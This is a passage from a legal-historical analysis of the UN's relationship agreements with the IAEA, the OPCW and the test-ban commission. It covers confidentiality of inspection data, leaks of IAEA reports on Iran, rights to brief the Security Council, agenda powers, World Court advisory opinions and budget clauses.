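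Their objection still has some support in the record. Because a finding of non-compliance triggers a report, governments that do not want a report have a reason to avoid the finding. The Board avoided one for this reason with Iran in 2003, and perhaps also with South Korea in 2004. This did not require inspectors to change their account of the facts. The Director General described Iran's breaches in 2003, and the Board used the same description when it found non-compliance nearly two years later. Politics affected whether and when the breaches were labelled non-compliance, which the Statute leaves to governments. That is less damaging than pressure on inspectors to alter their results, but it weakens the claim that a finding of non-compliance is purely technical.

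A state may also retaliate against the Agency for reporting it, but removing the duty to report might not protect inspectors' access. Iran seems to retaliate against formal criticism of any kind. It reduced inspections after the Agency reported it to the Council in February 2006, and in November 2025 it cancelled an inspection arrangement over a resolution that did not report it to the Council.

The Agency's internal records would be the best evidence on whether the duty distorts technical judgments. Drafts of the Director General's reports from the weeks before a vote would show whether his staff softened or hardened their conclusions as a referral came closer. Comparing how the Board treated similar breaches by friends and rivals of its most powerful members would also help, as would comparing inspectors' access before and after each report. Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter,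 because the Board has reported only six states since 1957 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and two of them, Romania and Libya, wanted the world to know what they had given up.

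## Information requests from the United Nations and the protection of confidential material

When the IAEA's Board reported Iran in September 2026, it chose which papers to send to the United Nations. The UN can also request information it has not been offered, and each of the three relationship agreements obliges the technical body to cooperate. But each agreement has a confidentiality clause that lets either side withhold information it received in confidence.

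The duty to supply information can conflict with the right to withhold it, because inspectors learn much that is unrelated to violations. They see how a factory makes its products, where a state keeps its nuclear material and how well that material is guarded. A government that admitted inspectors on a promise of confidentiality will want to know whether its rivals on the Security Council could obtain their notes.

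### What the clauses require

| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2000) | Test-ban commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can call on the duty | Security Council | Security Council or General Assembly | "The United Nations" |
| Limit written into the duty | What the Council requires for peace and security | The OPCW's competence and "the provisions of the Convention" | The commission's competence and "the provisions of the Treaty" |
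| What the body may withhold | Information that would break the confidence of a member or other source | Information that the Convention or the OPCW's confidentiality policy protects | Information that the commission's confidentiality policy protects |
| Does the right to withhold give way to the duty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The UN's duty to protect what it receives | None stated | "Appropriate protection" | Must preserve its confidential character |

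Of the three organizations, the IAEA has a duty to provide information to the fewest UN organs. In the IAEA's published text, the only exception to the confidentiality clause is Article IX, which concerns the Security Council. The General Assembly can ask for studies and information under Article VI, but the Agency supplies them only "in conformity with its Statute and to the extent practicable", and it can withhold anything that a member gave it in confidence. The OPCW, though less closely tied to the UN in most other respects, must respond to requests from the Assembly as well as the Council. The test-ban commission's duty is wider still, because it is owed to "the United Nations", which could include the Economic and Social Council or the Secretary-General.

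Each body judges for itself whether releasing information would breach confidentiality, and none of the agreements names anyone to review that judgment. Each body also holds its own files, so the UN could protest a refusal or adopt a resolution but could not seize the material.

All three bodies also agree to give information to the International Court of Justice, subject to their own confidentiality rules. Article X of the IAEA's agreement with the United Nations lets the Agency make arrangements to protect confidential information before it answers the Court. The Agency could therefore withhold information from the Court that Article IX would oblige it to give to the Security Council.

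### Brazil's amendment of 1957

The IAEA's confidentiality clause closely follows one written before the Agency existed, in the UN's 1947 agreement with the World Bank. The Bank had to protect what governments told it about their finances. Its clause makes no exception for the Security Council.

The American ten-point paper of March 1956, which the United Nations issued, did not mention secrecy. Its fourth point would have had the Agency supply the Security Council with the information the Council needed to keep the peace. Its eighth point called for "the fullest and promptest exchange" of appropriate information and documents, a phrase that went into Article VI unchanged.

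When the Advisory Committee met on 29 May 1957, the draft agreement had a confidentiality clause but no exception for the Council. Carlos Bernardes of Brazil proposed adding "subject to the provisions of Article IX". According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he did so "for the purpose of clarifying the text". The Committee agreed, apparently without discussion, and approved the article.

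Bernardes's amendment changed the substance of the clause by preventing the Agency from refusing the Security Council on grounds of confidentiality. Without the amendment, the clause provided that nothing in the agreement required the Agency to break a confidence, and "nothing in this Agreement" would have covered Article IX too.

The delegates may have assumed that the Council would come first, in which case "clarifying" was a fair description. The Soviet Union wanted a close tie to the Council, and the American paper had set no conditions on the Agency's duty to inform the Council. The Agency had no inspectors yet, so it held no confidential information from the governments present. Bernardes also led the Agency's Preparatory Commission. The record attributes several of his other amendments to the Commission, but not this one, so it is unclear whether the Commission gave up the protection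 or Brazil acted alone.

The Committee also changed the duty itself, again without recorded debate. Article IX had referred to information "with regard to" peace and security, and Bernardes replaced this with "in the exercise of its responsibility for". The new wording ties a request to the Council's own work, so the Council could not properly use Article IX to get information that a member wanted for commercial reasons.

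### Could the Security Council demand a state's nuclear secrets?

If the Security Council asked the IAEA for the layout of an enrichment plant that inspectors had visited, a lawyer for the Council would first point out that the confidentiality clause is "subject to" Article IX, so Article IX prevails. The lawyer could add that Article VI limits the Agency's duty to what its Statute allows, and that the drafters seem to have deliberately left this condition out of Article IX.

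A lawyer for the inspected state would instead cite the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the Agency to pass what it learns to "any State, organization or person". The agreement makes an exception for the Board of Governors and for staff who need the information for their work, but not for the Security Council. The state never signed the relationship agreement, and its own safeguards agreement came later. The lawyer could also argue that the layout isn't "required", because the Council needs to know whether the state is cheating and could learn that from a summary.

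The Council has acknowledged the Agency's duty of secrecy. The preamble to Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, calls on the Agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The same resolution asked the Director General for regular reports on Iran, so the Council evidently thought that he could report to it and still protect those secrets.

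Between the Agency and the UN, the Council has the better argument, because Brazil's amendment has no obvious purpose except to make the Agency answer the Council even when the material is confidential. But by answering, the Agency would risk breaking its safeguards agreement with the state. A binding Council decision would largely remove that risk, because Article 103 of the Charter puts UN members' Charter obligations above their other treaty obligations, and the state could hardly complain that the Agency had done what the Council ordered. A request would not have the same force. No court has ruled on the point.

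The Council can also bypass the Agency and order the state to disclose the information. In November 2002 it gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes, and Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages. The five permanent members received complete copies, while the ten elected members received a version from which inspectors had removed details that could help someone build a weapon. Syria, then an elected member, objected to the unequal treatment. Material sent to the Security Council goes to fifteen governments, and Article IX of the 1957 agreement has no rule on which of them may read it.

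### How the OPCW's duty leads back to its own secrecy rules

The OPCW agreement also puts the duty to inform above the right to withhold, but one has to follow the cross-references to see what this achieves. In the text that the UN General Assembly approved, the steps are these:

1. Article XIII lets the OPCW withhold information that the Chemical Weapons Convention or its own confidentiality policy obliges it to protect.
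2. That right is subject to Article II(3), under which the OPCW must give the Council and the Assembly the information they need.
3. Article II(3) applies only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention".
4. The Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, which restricts what the OPCW may release.

Under the Annex, a state can designate information about itself as confidential. The OPCW may release any information if the state it concerns expressly consents. Without consent, the OPCW may release classified information only through procedures that ensure the release is in "strict conformity with the needs of this Convention", and the Conference of the States Parties approves those procedures.

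Article II(3) still has some effect on this reading. If the Convention permits a release, Article II(3) requires it, so the OPCW can't refuse a request merely because its staff would rather be cautious. One could still object, with some force, that if the Convention's secrecy rules always prevail, there was no reason to make the right to withhold subject to anything.

The Council could therefore probably obtain evidence that a member had used or hidden chemical weapons, because acting on violations is one of the Convention's needs. It probably could not obtain the process a company uses to make a pesticide, even if inspectors had seen it. Cases in between are harder, such as the customer list of a chemical plant that may have sold ingredients to a weapons programme. A binding Council decision would again strengthen the UN's position through Article 103, although the OPCW, which isn't a UN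 member, could still say that its own treaty prevented it from sharing the information.

A separate provision, Article II(2) of the agreement, covers referrals of grave breaches and requires the OPCW to include "relevant information and conclusions" with them. Article XIII does not list that paragraph among the exceptions to the OPCW's right to withhold confidential information. Read literally, the agreement could therefore allow the OPCW to refer a case but withhold the confidential part. But the Convention also requires the OPCW to include the information, so it would be difficult for the OPCW to rely on this gap.

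### Why the test-ban commission has less to hide

The commission's clause resembles the OPCW's. In the text before the UN General Assembly in 2000, the commission's duty to inform the UN applies only in accordance with the test-ban treaty, which, like the OPCW's treaty, requires every precaution to protect information about civil and military facilities. But the UN also "shall preserve the confidential character" of what it receives, a firmer promise than either of the other agreements contains.

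The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission needs the promise of confidentiality less than the IAEA or the OPCW would. The most sensitive material under the treaty would come from inspectors, and the commission cannot send any. It mostly holds monitoring-station readings, which all the signatory states can already see. The UN could probably obtain these readings on request, and would learn few national secrets from them.

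If the Security Council asked for raw CTBTO data, the UN would have to decide who may see it. The UN would have to keep the data from states that have not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because they have no right to it. One of those states, Pakistan, holds an elected seat on the Council in 2025 and 2026.

### IAEA reports and how they leak

The Security Council has avoided most of these problems by asking the IAEA for its conclusions and not for its inspectors' notes. In March 2006 it asked the Director General to report within 30 days, to the Board and "in parallel" to the Council, on whether Iran was taking the steps the Board had asked for. Later resolutions on Iran used the same arrangement, and the Council learned from the reports whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

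Even conclusions can expose people. In 2007 the Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian scientist, on its sanctions list and stated next to his name that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. In November 2020 attackers killed him near Tehran with a remote-controlled machine gun, and Iran blamed Israel. Israel did not learn of his importance from the Agency, as its intelligence services had other sources. But the listing put the inspectors' private request into a public UN document.

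Far more information gets out through leaks. The Agency circulates the Director General's reports on Iran to member states as restricted documents. The Board has often published them after its meetings, but journalists rarely have to wait for that. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities in* (2026) described one confidential report in June. The next one to leak came out on 13 November. The Associated Press had seen it within hours, and Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* carried the AP's account by 12:17 GMT.

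Reuters also had the November report. Its story, published by Al-Monitor as *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), quotes the Agency's admission that it does not know the "exact location" of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan. Iran can reasonably regard the plant's location as sensitive, because two countries have bombed its other plants.

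The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks, which he called a "structural and intentional flaw" in how the Agency is run. Ten days earlier, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, had gone further and accused Director General Rafael Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* (2026) reports that he made the accusation to the Russian broadcaster RT.

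The leaks are real, but they do not prove what Eslami alleged. A report that goes to dozens of governments can reach a journalist through any of them, without help from the Director General. Iran also has an interest in discrediting an Agency that had just reported it to the Security Council. The leaks do show that the confidentiality clause is not the weak point. The November report reached the press on the day the members received it, before any UN organ could have asked for it, so a stricter agreement with the UN would not have prevented the leak.

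It is hard to tell how much the leaks have harmed the Agency. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it in July 2025, citing security concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran would probably have restricted inspections after the bombing even if every report had stayed secret.

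### Evidence from Syria

The OPCW has given UN investigators much more detailed material than the IAEA has given the Security Council. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission examined reports of chemical attacks in Syria. Its job was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. In Resolution 2235 of August 2015, the Security Council created a joint OPCW–UN investigation to identify those responsible and asked the fact-finding mission to give the investigators full access to its evidence, including medical records, interview tapes and transcripts.

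That request was for raw files, which the Council never sought from the IAEA in the Iran case. It caused no open clash with the Convention's secrecy rules. All fifteen Council members, including Russia, voted for the resolution, and much of the evidence came from witnesses and doctors rather than the Syrian state. Disclosure also clearly served the needs of the Convention, whose central rule is that nobody may use chemical weapons.

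The joint investigation ended in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal. By then the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which the General Assembly had created in December 2016, was also collecting evidence of serious crimes in Syria. This UN office in Geneva prepares files for prosecutors but cannot try anyone itself. The Assembly asked states and the UN system to cooperate with it, but the OPCW is outside the UN system.

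The OPCW's members settled the matter themselves at a special session in June 2018. The Conference of the States Parties voted 82 to 24 for a decision that instructed the Technical Secretariat to "preserve and provide information" to the Geneva mechanism and to other relevant investigators working under the UN. The decision also told the OPCW to start identifying the perpetrators. Russia, Syria and Iran voted against it.

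Evidence that helps a prosecutor arguably meets one of the Convention's needs. Article VII obliges members to make the Convention's prohibitions part of their criminal law and to give one another legal assistance, so the drafters planned for the prosecution of people who use chemical weapons. Opponents could still argue that the Conference went beyond the Convention, because the OPCW exists to verify a ban and a trial in a German or French court may seem outside that role.

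The vote also settled whether the OPCW could release the evidence, which the relationship agreement leaves open. If the Assembly had demanded the evidence under Article II(3), the OPCW would have had to work out whether the Convention allowed its release. The UN instead received it because the OPCW's members, acting through the Conference, which approves the procedures for releasing classified information, told the staff to provide it.

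Even after the decision, the Annex still protects some of the OPCW's files, including the declarations that Syria submitted about its weapons programme. Syria's consent would be the simplest way to release these declarations. Bashar al-Assad's government was never likely to consent, but it fell in December 2024. The new authorities have promised to cooperate with the OPCW, so consent is now a realistic possibility.

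Witnesses have their own claim to confidentiality. Some spoke to OPCW investigators while their relatives still lived under the government they were accusing. Prosecutors may have to show a witness's statement to the defence, which the OPCW never does when it writes a report. An investigator who passes on an interview without asking the witness could therefore endanger people and make future witnesses less willing to talk.

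The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality came from inside the organisation and, like the leaks in Vienna, did not involve the UN. In 2019, internal documents about its investigation of a 2018 attack in Douma appeared online, including an engineering assessment that questioned how gas cylinders had come to be where inspectors found them. An inquiry commissioned by the Director-General concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their obligations. Their supporters saw them as whistle-blowers, while the OPCW stood by its report on the attack.

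### Tsunami warnings and Fukushima

The test-ban commission's most important releases of data were unrelated to nuclear tests. On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The commission's stations recorded the earthquake, but the commission sent its data to governments for checking the test ban and had no arrangement for sending it to tsunami warning centres.

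The test-ban commission's members met in special session in March 2005 and let the secretariat send data to tsunami warning centres as a trial. They made the arrangement permanent in November 2006. A warning centre must first be recognised by UNESCO's oceanographic commission and then sign an agreement with the test-ban commission. Japan was the first to sign one, in 2008. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck off its coast, centres in Japan and around the Pacific received the test-ban commission's readings within minutes.

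The same earthquake wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A monitoring station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres away, detected radioactive material the following day, and other stations tracked it around the northern hemisphere over the next weeks. The commission's measurements of the release were among the best in the world, but its rules allowed it to share them only with member states.

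Governments could use the data themselves, and some published their findings. Austria's weather service used the readings to estimate how much radioactive iodine and caesium the plant was releasing, and published the figures while officials in Japan were still giving out little information. Within about a week of the accident, the commission was also supplying its results to the IAEA and the World Health Organization, with its members' agreement.

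The agreement with the UN was of little use in either emergency. It obliges the commission to inform "the United Nations", but UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the IAEA are separate organizations, so none of them could have demanded the data under Article II(3). The commission's members had to consent, which they did within days for Fukushima, but they took almost two years to approve a permanent tsunami service. That delay is understandable, because some governments feared that data collected for verification would be used for other purposes, and scientists had to show that the stations could deliver it fast enough to help.

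The commission also depends on states' consent to receive monitoring data in the first place. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear specialists. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations that might have detected the radioactive traces stopped sending data. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending it was voluntary. His claim had some basis, because the treaty is not in force. The stations later resumed transmission. If the Security Council had asked for their readings that week, the commission would have had none to send, even if it had cooperated fully.

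## The right to attend, speak and propose agenda items, and access to the World Court

The heads of the three technical bodies can also present their findings to the United Nations in person. All three agreements give them the right to attend the General Assembly, but they may attend the Security Council only by invitation.

The table compares the IAEA's published text of its agreement with the texts in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization* (2001) and the United Nations' *Agreement to Regulate the Relationship* (2000).

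| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2000) | Test-ban commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General at the body's governing organs | May take part without a vote | May take part without a vote | May take part without a vote |
| Body's head at the General Assembly | May attend plenary meetings and take part in committees | Same | Same |
| Body's head at the Economic and Social Council | May take part without a vote | May take part without a vote | By invitation |
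| Body's head at the Security Council | By invitation | By invitation, "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" | By invitation |
| Items the UN proposes | Must go on the provisional agenda | Brought to the attention of the OPCW's organs | Brought to the commission's attention |
| Items the body proposes | Brought to the attention of UN organs | Same | Same |
| UN resolutions | Agency must consider them and report on request | Director-General passes them on and reports back | Executive Secretary passes them on and reports back |
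| Advisory opinions of the World Court | General permission to ask | Assembly decides on each request | No right to ask |

### Who may attend what

The agreements call these arrangements "reciprocal representation", but they do not give the two sides the same access. The Secretary-General may attend meetings of the IAEA Board and the OPCW Executive Council whenever they discuss matters of common interest. Those bodies decide whether to report a state, but the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW have no equal right to attend when the Security Council discusses how to respond to a report.

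The United States had suggested more generous terms in a 1956 paper issued by the United Nations. Point 6 would have let the Agency's representatives take part "when appropriate" in Council meetings on matters that interested the Agency. The paper did not specify who would judge what was appropriate. If the Agency could, its Director General might have attended without an invitation. The final agreement leaves the decision to the Council. When the Advisory Committee reviewed the article on 29 May 1957, it made only minor wording changes, and the United Nations record contains no discussion of access to the Council.

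The clause that replaced the American idea adds almost nothing to the Security Council's rules of procedure. Rule 39 already lets the Council invite anyone it considers competent to supply information or other assistance, and the agreement uses nearly the same words. An AI body that wanted a standing right to attend the Council would be asking for something that none of the three bodies has.

The OPCW's Director-General also needs a mandate from the OPCW's Executive Council to brief the Security Council. If granting a mandate counts as a matter of substance, 14 of the Executive Council's 41 members could block it by abstaining. The agreement doesn't say whether each appearance needs its own mandate or a standing one would do. The requirement stops a Director-General from speaking for the members without their consent, but it could also cause delay when the Security Council wants to hear about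 a chemical attack within hours.

The text lets the organizations' heads attend plenary meetings of the General Assembly only "for the purposes of consultation", but in practice the Assembly allows more. The IAEA's Director General presents the agency's annual report there in person. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that he had just done so (IAEA (2025)).

All three agreements also let a body submit written statements without an invitation, and UN staff must distribute them to every member of the appropriate organ. If the Security Council refused to hear a Director General, he could therefore still send his findings to all fifteen members, though they could not question him about them.

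### Briefings to the Security Council

An invitation to brief the Security Council is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto it. Usually the country holding the monthly presidency proposes the speakers and no member objects. If a member objects, the invitation needs nine votes.

Grossi's briefing of 27 October 2026 followed the IAEA Board's report on Iran. Bahrain, Britain, Denmark, France, Latvia and the United States called the meeting, and Russia and China tried and failed to prevent it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Besides asking for access, Grossi told the Council that the Agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. Governments that wanted pressure on Iran could cite the missing inspections, and those that opposed it could cite the lack of rebuilding. Iran's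 deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, attacked the Council for its silence about the American and Israeli strikes. No new measures followed, and Al-Monitor described the referral as largely symbolic.

The Council had discussed Iran in July without hearing from Grossi. Bahrain and the Council's five European members asked for that meeting and expected a UN official to brief, according to *Iran* (2026), a preview by the non-profit Security Council Report. Russia demanded a procedural vote to stop the briefing, and China supported it, arguing that the Council's 2015 resolution on Iran had expired, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. They lost the vote. Iran's ambassador thanked Pakistan and Somalia for abstaining and argued that UN staff had no mandate to brief the Council, according to another United Nations transcript.

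*USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue* (2026) is the text of remarks by Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs. Citing the Secretary-General's latest report, she said that the IAEA had done no field verification under Iran's safeguards agreement. She could repeat that finding, but she had no inspectors of her own and could not have answered detailed questions about it.

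Russia raised the same objection when the Council met on 17 September to vote on the sanctions panel, as Anadolu Agency reported, and the meeting again went ahead. Russia and China do not object on principle to briefings on Iran. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, they were among the governments that asked for an emergency meeting, where Grossi warned that a hit on the Bushehr reactor could release radiation.

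The Council usually hears about the OPCW's work from someone outside the OPCW. The OPCW sends it a monthly report on Syria through the Secretary-General, as a 2013 Council resolution requires, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, then briefs the members. In June 2026 she described the discovery of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria, including types used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to a United Nations summary. She briefed the Council again after a further report in late August, having recently met the OPCW's new Director-General, according to a United Nations transcript. The mandate clause may contribute to this practice, but the 2013 resolution's requirement that reports go through the Secretary-General is a simpler explanation.

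OPCW heads sometimes address the Security Council. In February 2023 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, briefed it on his investigators' finding that the Syrian air force had carried out the 2018 chemical attack in Douma. Russia rejected the finding and the Council took no action. In October 2020 Russia, which held the presidency, invited José Bustani, a former Director-General, to speak about the same attack. Six members voted against hearing him and three voted in favour, so the Russian ambassador read out Bustani's statement instead.

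Legally, the right of audience is little more than a courtesy, because the Security Council can hear anyone and need not hear the head of a technical body. In 2023 it heard a co-founder of Anthropic, although the company had no agreement with the UN.

Being able to address the Security Council can be valuable in itself. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had relied on that story in its case against Iraq. The invasion still began two weeks later, but ElBaradei had contradicted a permanent member in front of the Council and on the public record.

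Grossi used the Council differently in May 2023, when he presented five principles for protecting the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. One was that nobody should attack the plant or fire from it. The Council did not adopt the principles, but no member openly opposed them. When drones struck the plant in April 2024, Grossi could therefore point to a breach of principles he had put to the whole Council. He could have set out the same principles in a written report, but it would probably have attracted less attention.

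These briefings depended on a government willing to ask for the meeting and on findings that other members wanted to hear, and the attendance clause did not ensure either. Such a clause is still useful to a new body that governments do not yet take seriously, because an invitation looks more normal when an agreement provides for it.

### Who can put an item on whose agenda

The 1957 agreement treats the two sides unequally over agendas. If the UN proposes an item, the IAEA's Director General "shall include" it in the provisional agenda of the Board, the General Conference or another suitable organ. If the IAEA proposes one, the Secretary-General only has to bring it to the attention of the appropriate UN organ "in accordance with his authority".

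The American paper had been more even-handed. Under its seventh point, the Agency would have put appropriate UN items on its agendas after the heads of the two organizations consulted, and the Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council would have done the same for the Agency's items.

On 29 May 1957 Carlos Bernardes of Brazil proposed making the two organizations' duties equal by requiring the Secretary-General to put the Agency's items on the General Assembly's provisional agenda. Dag Hammarskjöld replied that the Charter did not allow a Secretary-General to bind himself in this way, and that there had to be room for discussion before the Assembly accepted an item. The UN's legal counsel, Constantin Stavropoulos, added that the stricter wording was customary for specialized agencies but did not suit the Secretary-General.

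Bernardes then tried to weaken the Agency's duty instead. He suggested that both sides should only have to "consider" each other's items, because the draft committed the General Conference, the Board and the Director General before the Agency had any rules of procedure. When Ralph Bunche doubted that the two sides could be equals, Bernardes answered that reciprocity need not be absolute but should exist wherever possible. Hammarskjöld then invoked the UN's "aegis" and largely got his way, with support from Canada, India and the United States.

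His legal argument was sound, but it explains only why the UN could not promise more. To explain why the Agency had to promise more, he relied on the precedent of the specialized agencies, and the IAEA was not one of them.

The final agreement was closer to what Brazil wanted than the outcome of the meeting was. The draft of 29 May would have obliged the Agency to include UN items in "the agenda", but the agreement obliges the Director General to include them in the "provisional agenda". A provisional agenda is a draft that an organ can change when it meets. The UN can therefore make the Board decide whether to discuss an item, but cannot make the Board discuss it.

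The agreements of 2000 removed this inequality by giving both sides the weaker duty that the IAEA agreement had given only to the UN. The heads of the OPCW and the test-ban commission only have to bring agenda items proposed by the UN to the attention of their organs, under their own rules of procedure, and the Secretary-General does the same for items they propose. The change probably matters little in practice. Almost every UN member also belongs to the OPCW, so if a UN proposal has any real support, some government will be willing to put it forward there.

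### UN resolutions and the request of 1958

Under Article V of its agreement, the IAEA "shall consider" any resolution about it from the General Assembly or one of the UN's Councils. If the UN asks, the Agency must also report what it or its members have done in response. An earlier draft called for "prompt consideration", but the American delegate objected that the Agency's organs might not be in session when a resolution arrived. Hammarskjöld proposed a separate sentence about acting with all possible promptness. The Committee agreed, but the final article includes neither that sentence nor a deadline.

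The Economic and Social Council tested the article within a year. On 31 July 1958 it adopted a resolution on coordinating atomic work, in which it "expresses the hope" that the Agency would send an annual report in time for the Council's summer session. The UN forwarded the resolution on 20 August. The Board discussed it on 17 September and passed it to the General Conference.

According to the Director General's note in the IAEA's *Arrangements for a Possible Report to the Economic and Social Council* (1958), the Agency had to consider the resolution. It also had to report to the Council on matters within the Council's competence, but the agreement did not say how often. The resolution therefore did not legally oblige the Agency to report annually, although the General Conference could authorize annual reports.

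The note also gave practical reasons for cooperating. The Agency was likely to join the UN's technical assistance programme, which would give the two sides enough shared business to fill a yearly report. The timing was difficult because the Council met in July and the General Conference had to approve the reports first.

This was a mild test, because the Council had only expressed a hope and the Board was already considering sending it a report. Even so, the Agency established early on that a UN resolution obliges it to consider requests but does not oblige it to grant them.

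The later agreements require slightly less. The Secretary-General sends relevant resolutions to the head of each body, who shows them to its organs and reports back "as appropriate". Those organs do not have to consider them. The OPCW's clause covers resolutions of the General Assembly and the Security Council, while the commission's covers those of all the UN's principal organs. None of the three clauses weakens a binding Security Council decision.

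### Asking the World Court

Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court. An international organization can at most request an advisory opinion, which is the Court's answer to a legal question and is not normally binding. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can request an opinion on any legal question. The Assembly may authorize "other organs" of the UN and specialized agencies to request opinions on legal questions within the scope of their activities.

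Stavropoulos objected in 1957 to giving the IAEA standing permission to request advisory opinions, because it was neither a UN organ nor a specialized agency. He added that nobody could predict how the Court would react. The Americans suggested that the Agency obtain the General Assembly's authorization for each request. Bernardes pointed out that if the Charter let the Assembly authorize one request, it also let the Assembly authorize all future ones. Hammarskjöld preferred the American version, which followed his principles of 1956. Britain then proposed replacing the words "in each case" with a reference to the Charter.

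The final article promises that the UN "will take the necessary action" to let the Board or the General Conference seek advisory opinions from the Court. On 14 November 1957, the day it approved the agreement, the General Assembly gave the Agency a general authorization to do so. Brazil and the Soviet Union got what they wanted, but the doubt about the Charter remained. The Agency has never used the authorization, so the Court has not had to resolve that doubt.

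The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW's Conference and Executive Council to ask the Court for advisory opinions, but only with the General Assembly's authorization. The OPCW's agreement with the UN requires them to submit each request to the Assembly, which "will decide upon the request". A majority of the Assembly could therefore prevent the OPCW from asking the Court what a term in the Convention means, which is a notable constraint on a body that the UN recognizes as "independent". The test-ban commission has no right to request opinions and only promises to give the Court information. Under the test-ban treaty, the future CTBTO would have a right like the OPCW's.

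Even the IAEA can ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within its own activities. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside that agency's activities, though on the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can ask about its relations with the UN, which rules out many of the points that the agreements leave open, such as whether the Security Council can demand confidential safeguards information. The IAEA's Board could perhaps ask whether the Agency's Statute allowed it to report Iran in September 2026, which Russia and China deny. It could not easily ask whether the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran are still in force, because that question concerns the Council's powers more than the Agency's work. The General Assembly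 could ask the Court either question.

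## Budgets, staff and work done at the United Nations' request

A technical body can have the right to make all its own decisions and still depend on the United Nations for money, staff or inspectors' travel documents. The table compares the administrative clauses in the IAEA's text of its agreement, the OPCW agreement approved by the UN General Assembly, and the test-ban commission's agreement as submitted to the General Assembly in 2000.

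| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2000) | Test-ban commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Goes to the UN for recommendations on its "administrative aspects" | No duty to send it | No duty to send it |
| UN financial practices | Conforms as far as practicable and appropriate | Follows as far as practicable | Follows as far as practicable and appropriate |
| Staff conditions | Common standards where feasible, and cooperation in a common pension fund | Consultation when necessary | Consultation when necessary |
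| UN travel document | Staff may use it where states recognize it | Same, with allowance for the needs of verification | Same, under special arrangements |
| Cost of services | The two sides consult on the fairest way to pay | Separate arrangements | Separate arrangements |

### The budget dispute of 1957

Hammarskjöld's staff took the budget clause from the UN's agreements with the specialized agencies. The IAEA's Preparatory Commission deleted it, and on 29 May 1957 the Advisory Committee had to choose between the two drafts.

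Carlos Bernardes explained the Commission's reasons in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirty-First Meeting* (1957). The Agency's Statute did not provide for sending the budget to the UN, and he could not see how the Assembly could make recommendations on a budget that the Agency's own organs had already approved. Several members of the Commission had thought the procedure too slow, and some had also said it reduced the Agency's autonomy.

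The American delegate, Wadsworth, asked whether the Assembly had ever made recommendations on a specialized agency's budget. Hammarskjöld replied that it had not, although its budget committee could comment on how an agency was run. Wadsworth then saw no need for the clause, which his government had proposed 14 months earlier. He thought the heads of the two organizations would achieve more by working together.

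Emelyanov, the Soviet delegate, wanted to keep it. He argued that the Agency could ignore the Assembly's recommendations and might get useful advice. The French delegate saw no conflict with autonomy and thought the Assembly should be able to see what all bodies under UN auspices were spending. Bunche added that the Agency would not have to wait for the Assembly's views before adopting its budget.

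Bernardes was not persuaded. He objected that if the recommendations came after the General Conference had ended, the Agency would still have to report on what it had done about them. But most of the Committee did not want to delete the clause, so Hammarskjöld restored it.

His side was right that the clause gives the Assembly no power to change a budget figure. But the clause may cover more than the word "administrative" suggests. Safeguards are an administrative expense under the Agency's Statute, so the budget the Agency sends to the United Nations includes inspections. A majority in the Assembly that disliked an inspection programme could recommend spending less on it and argue that the clause allowed this.

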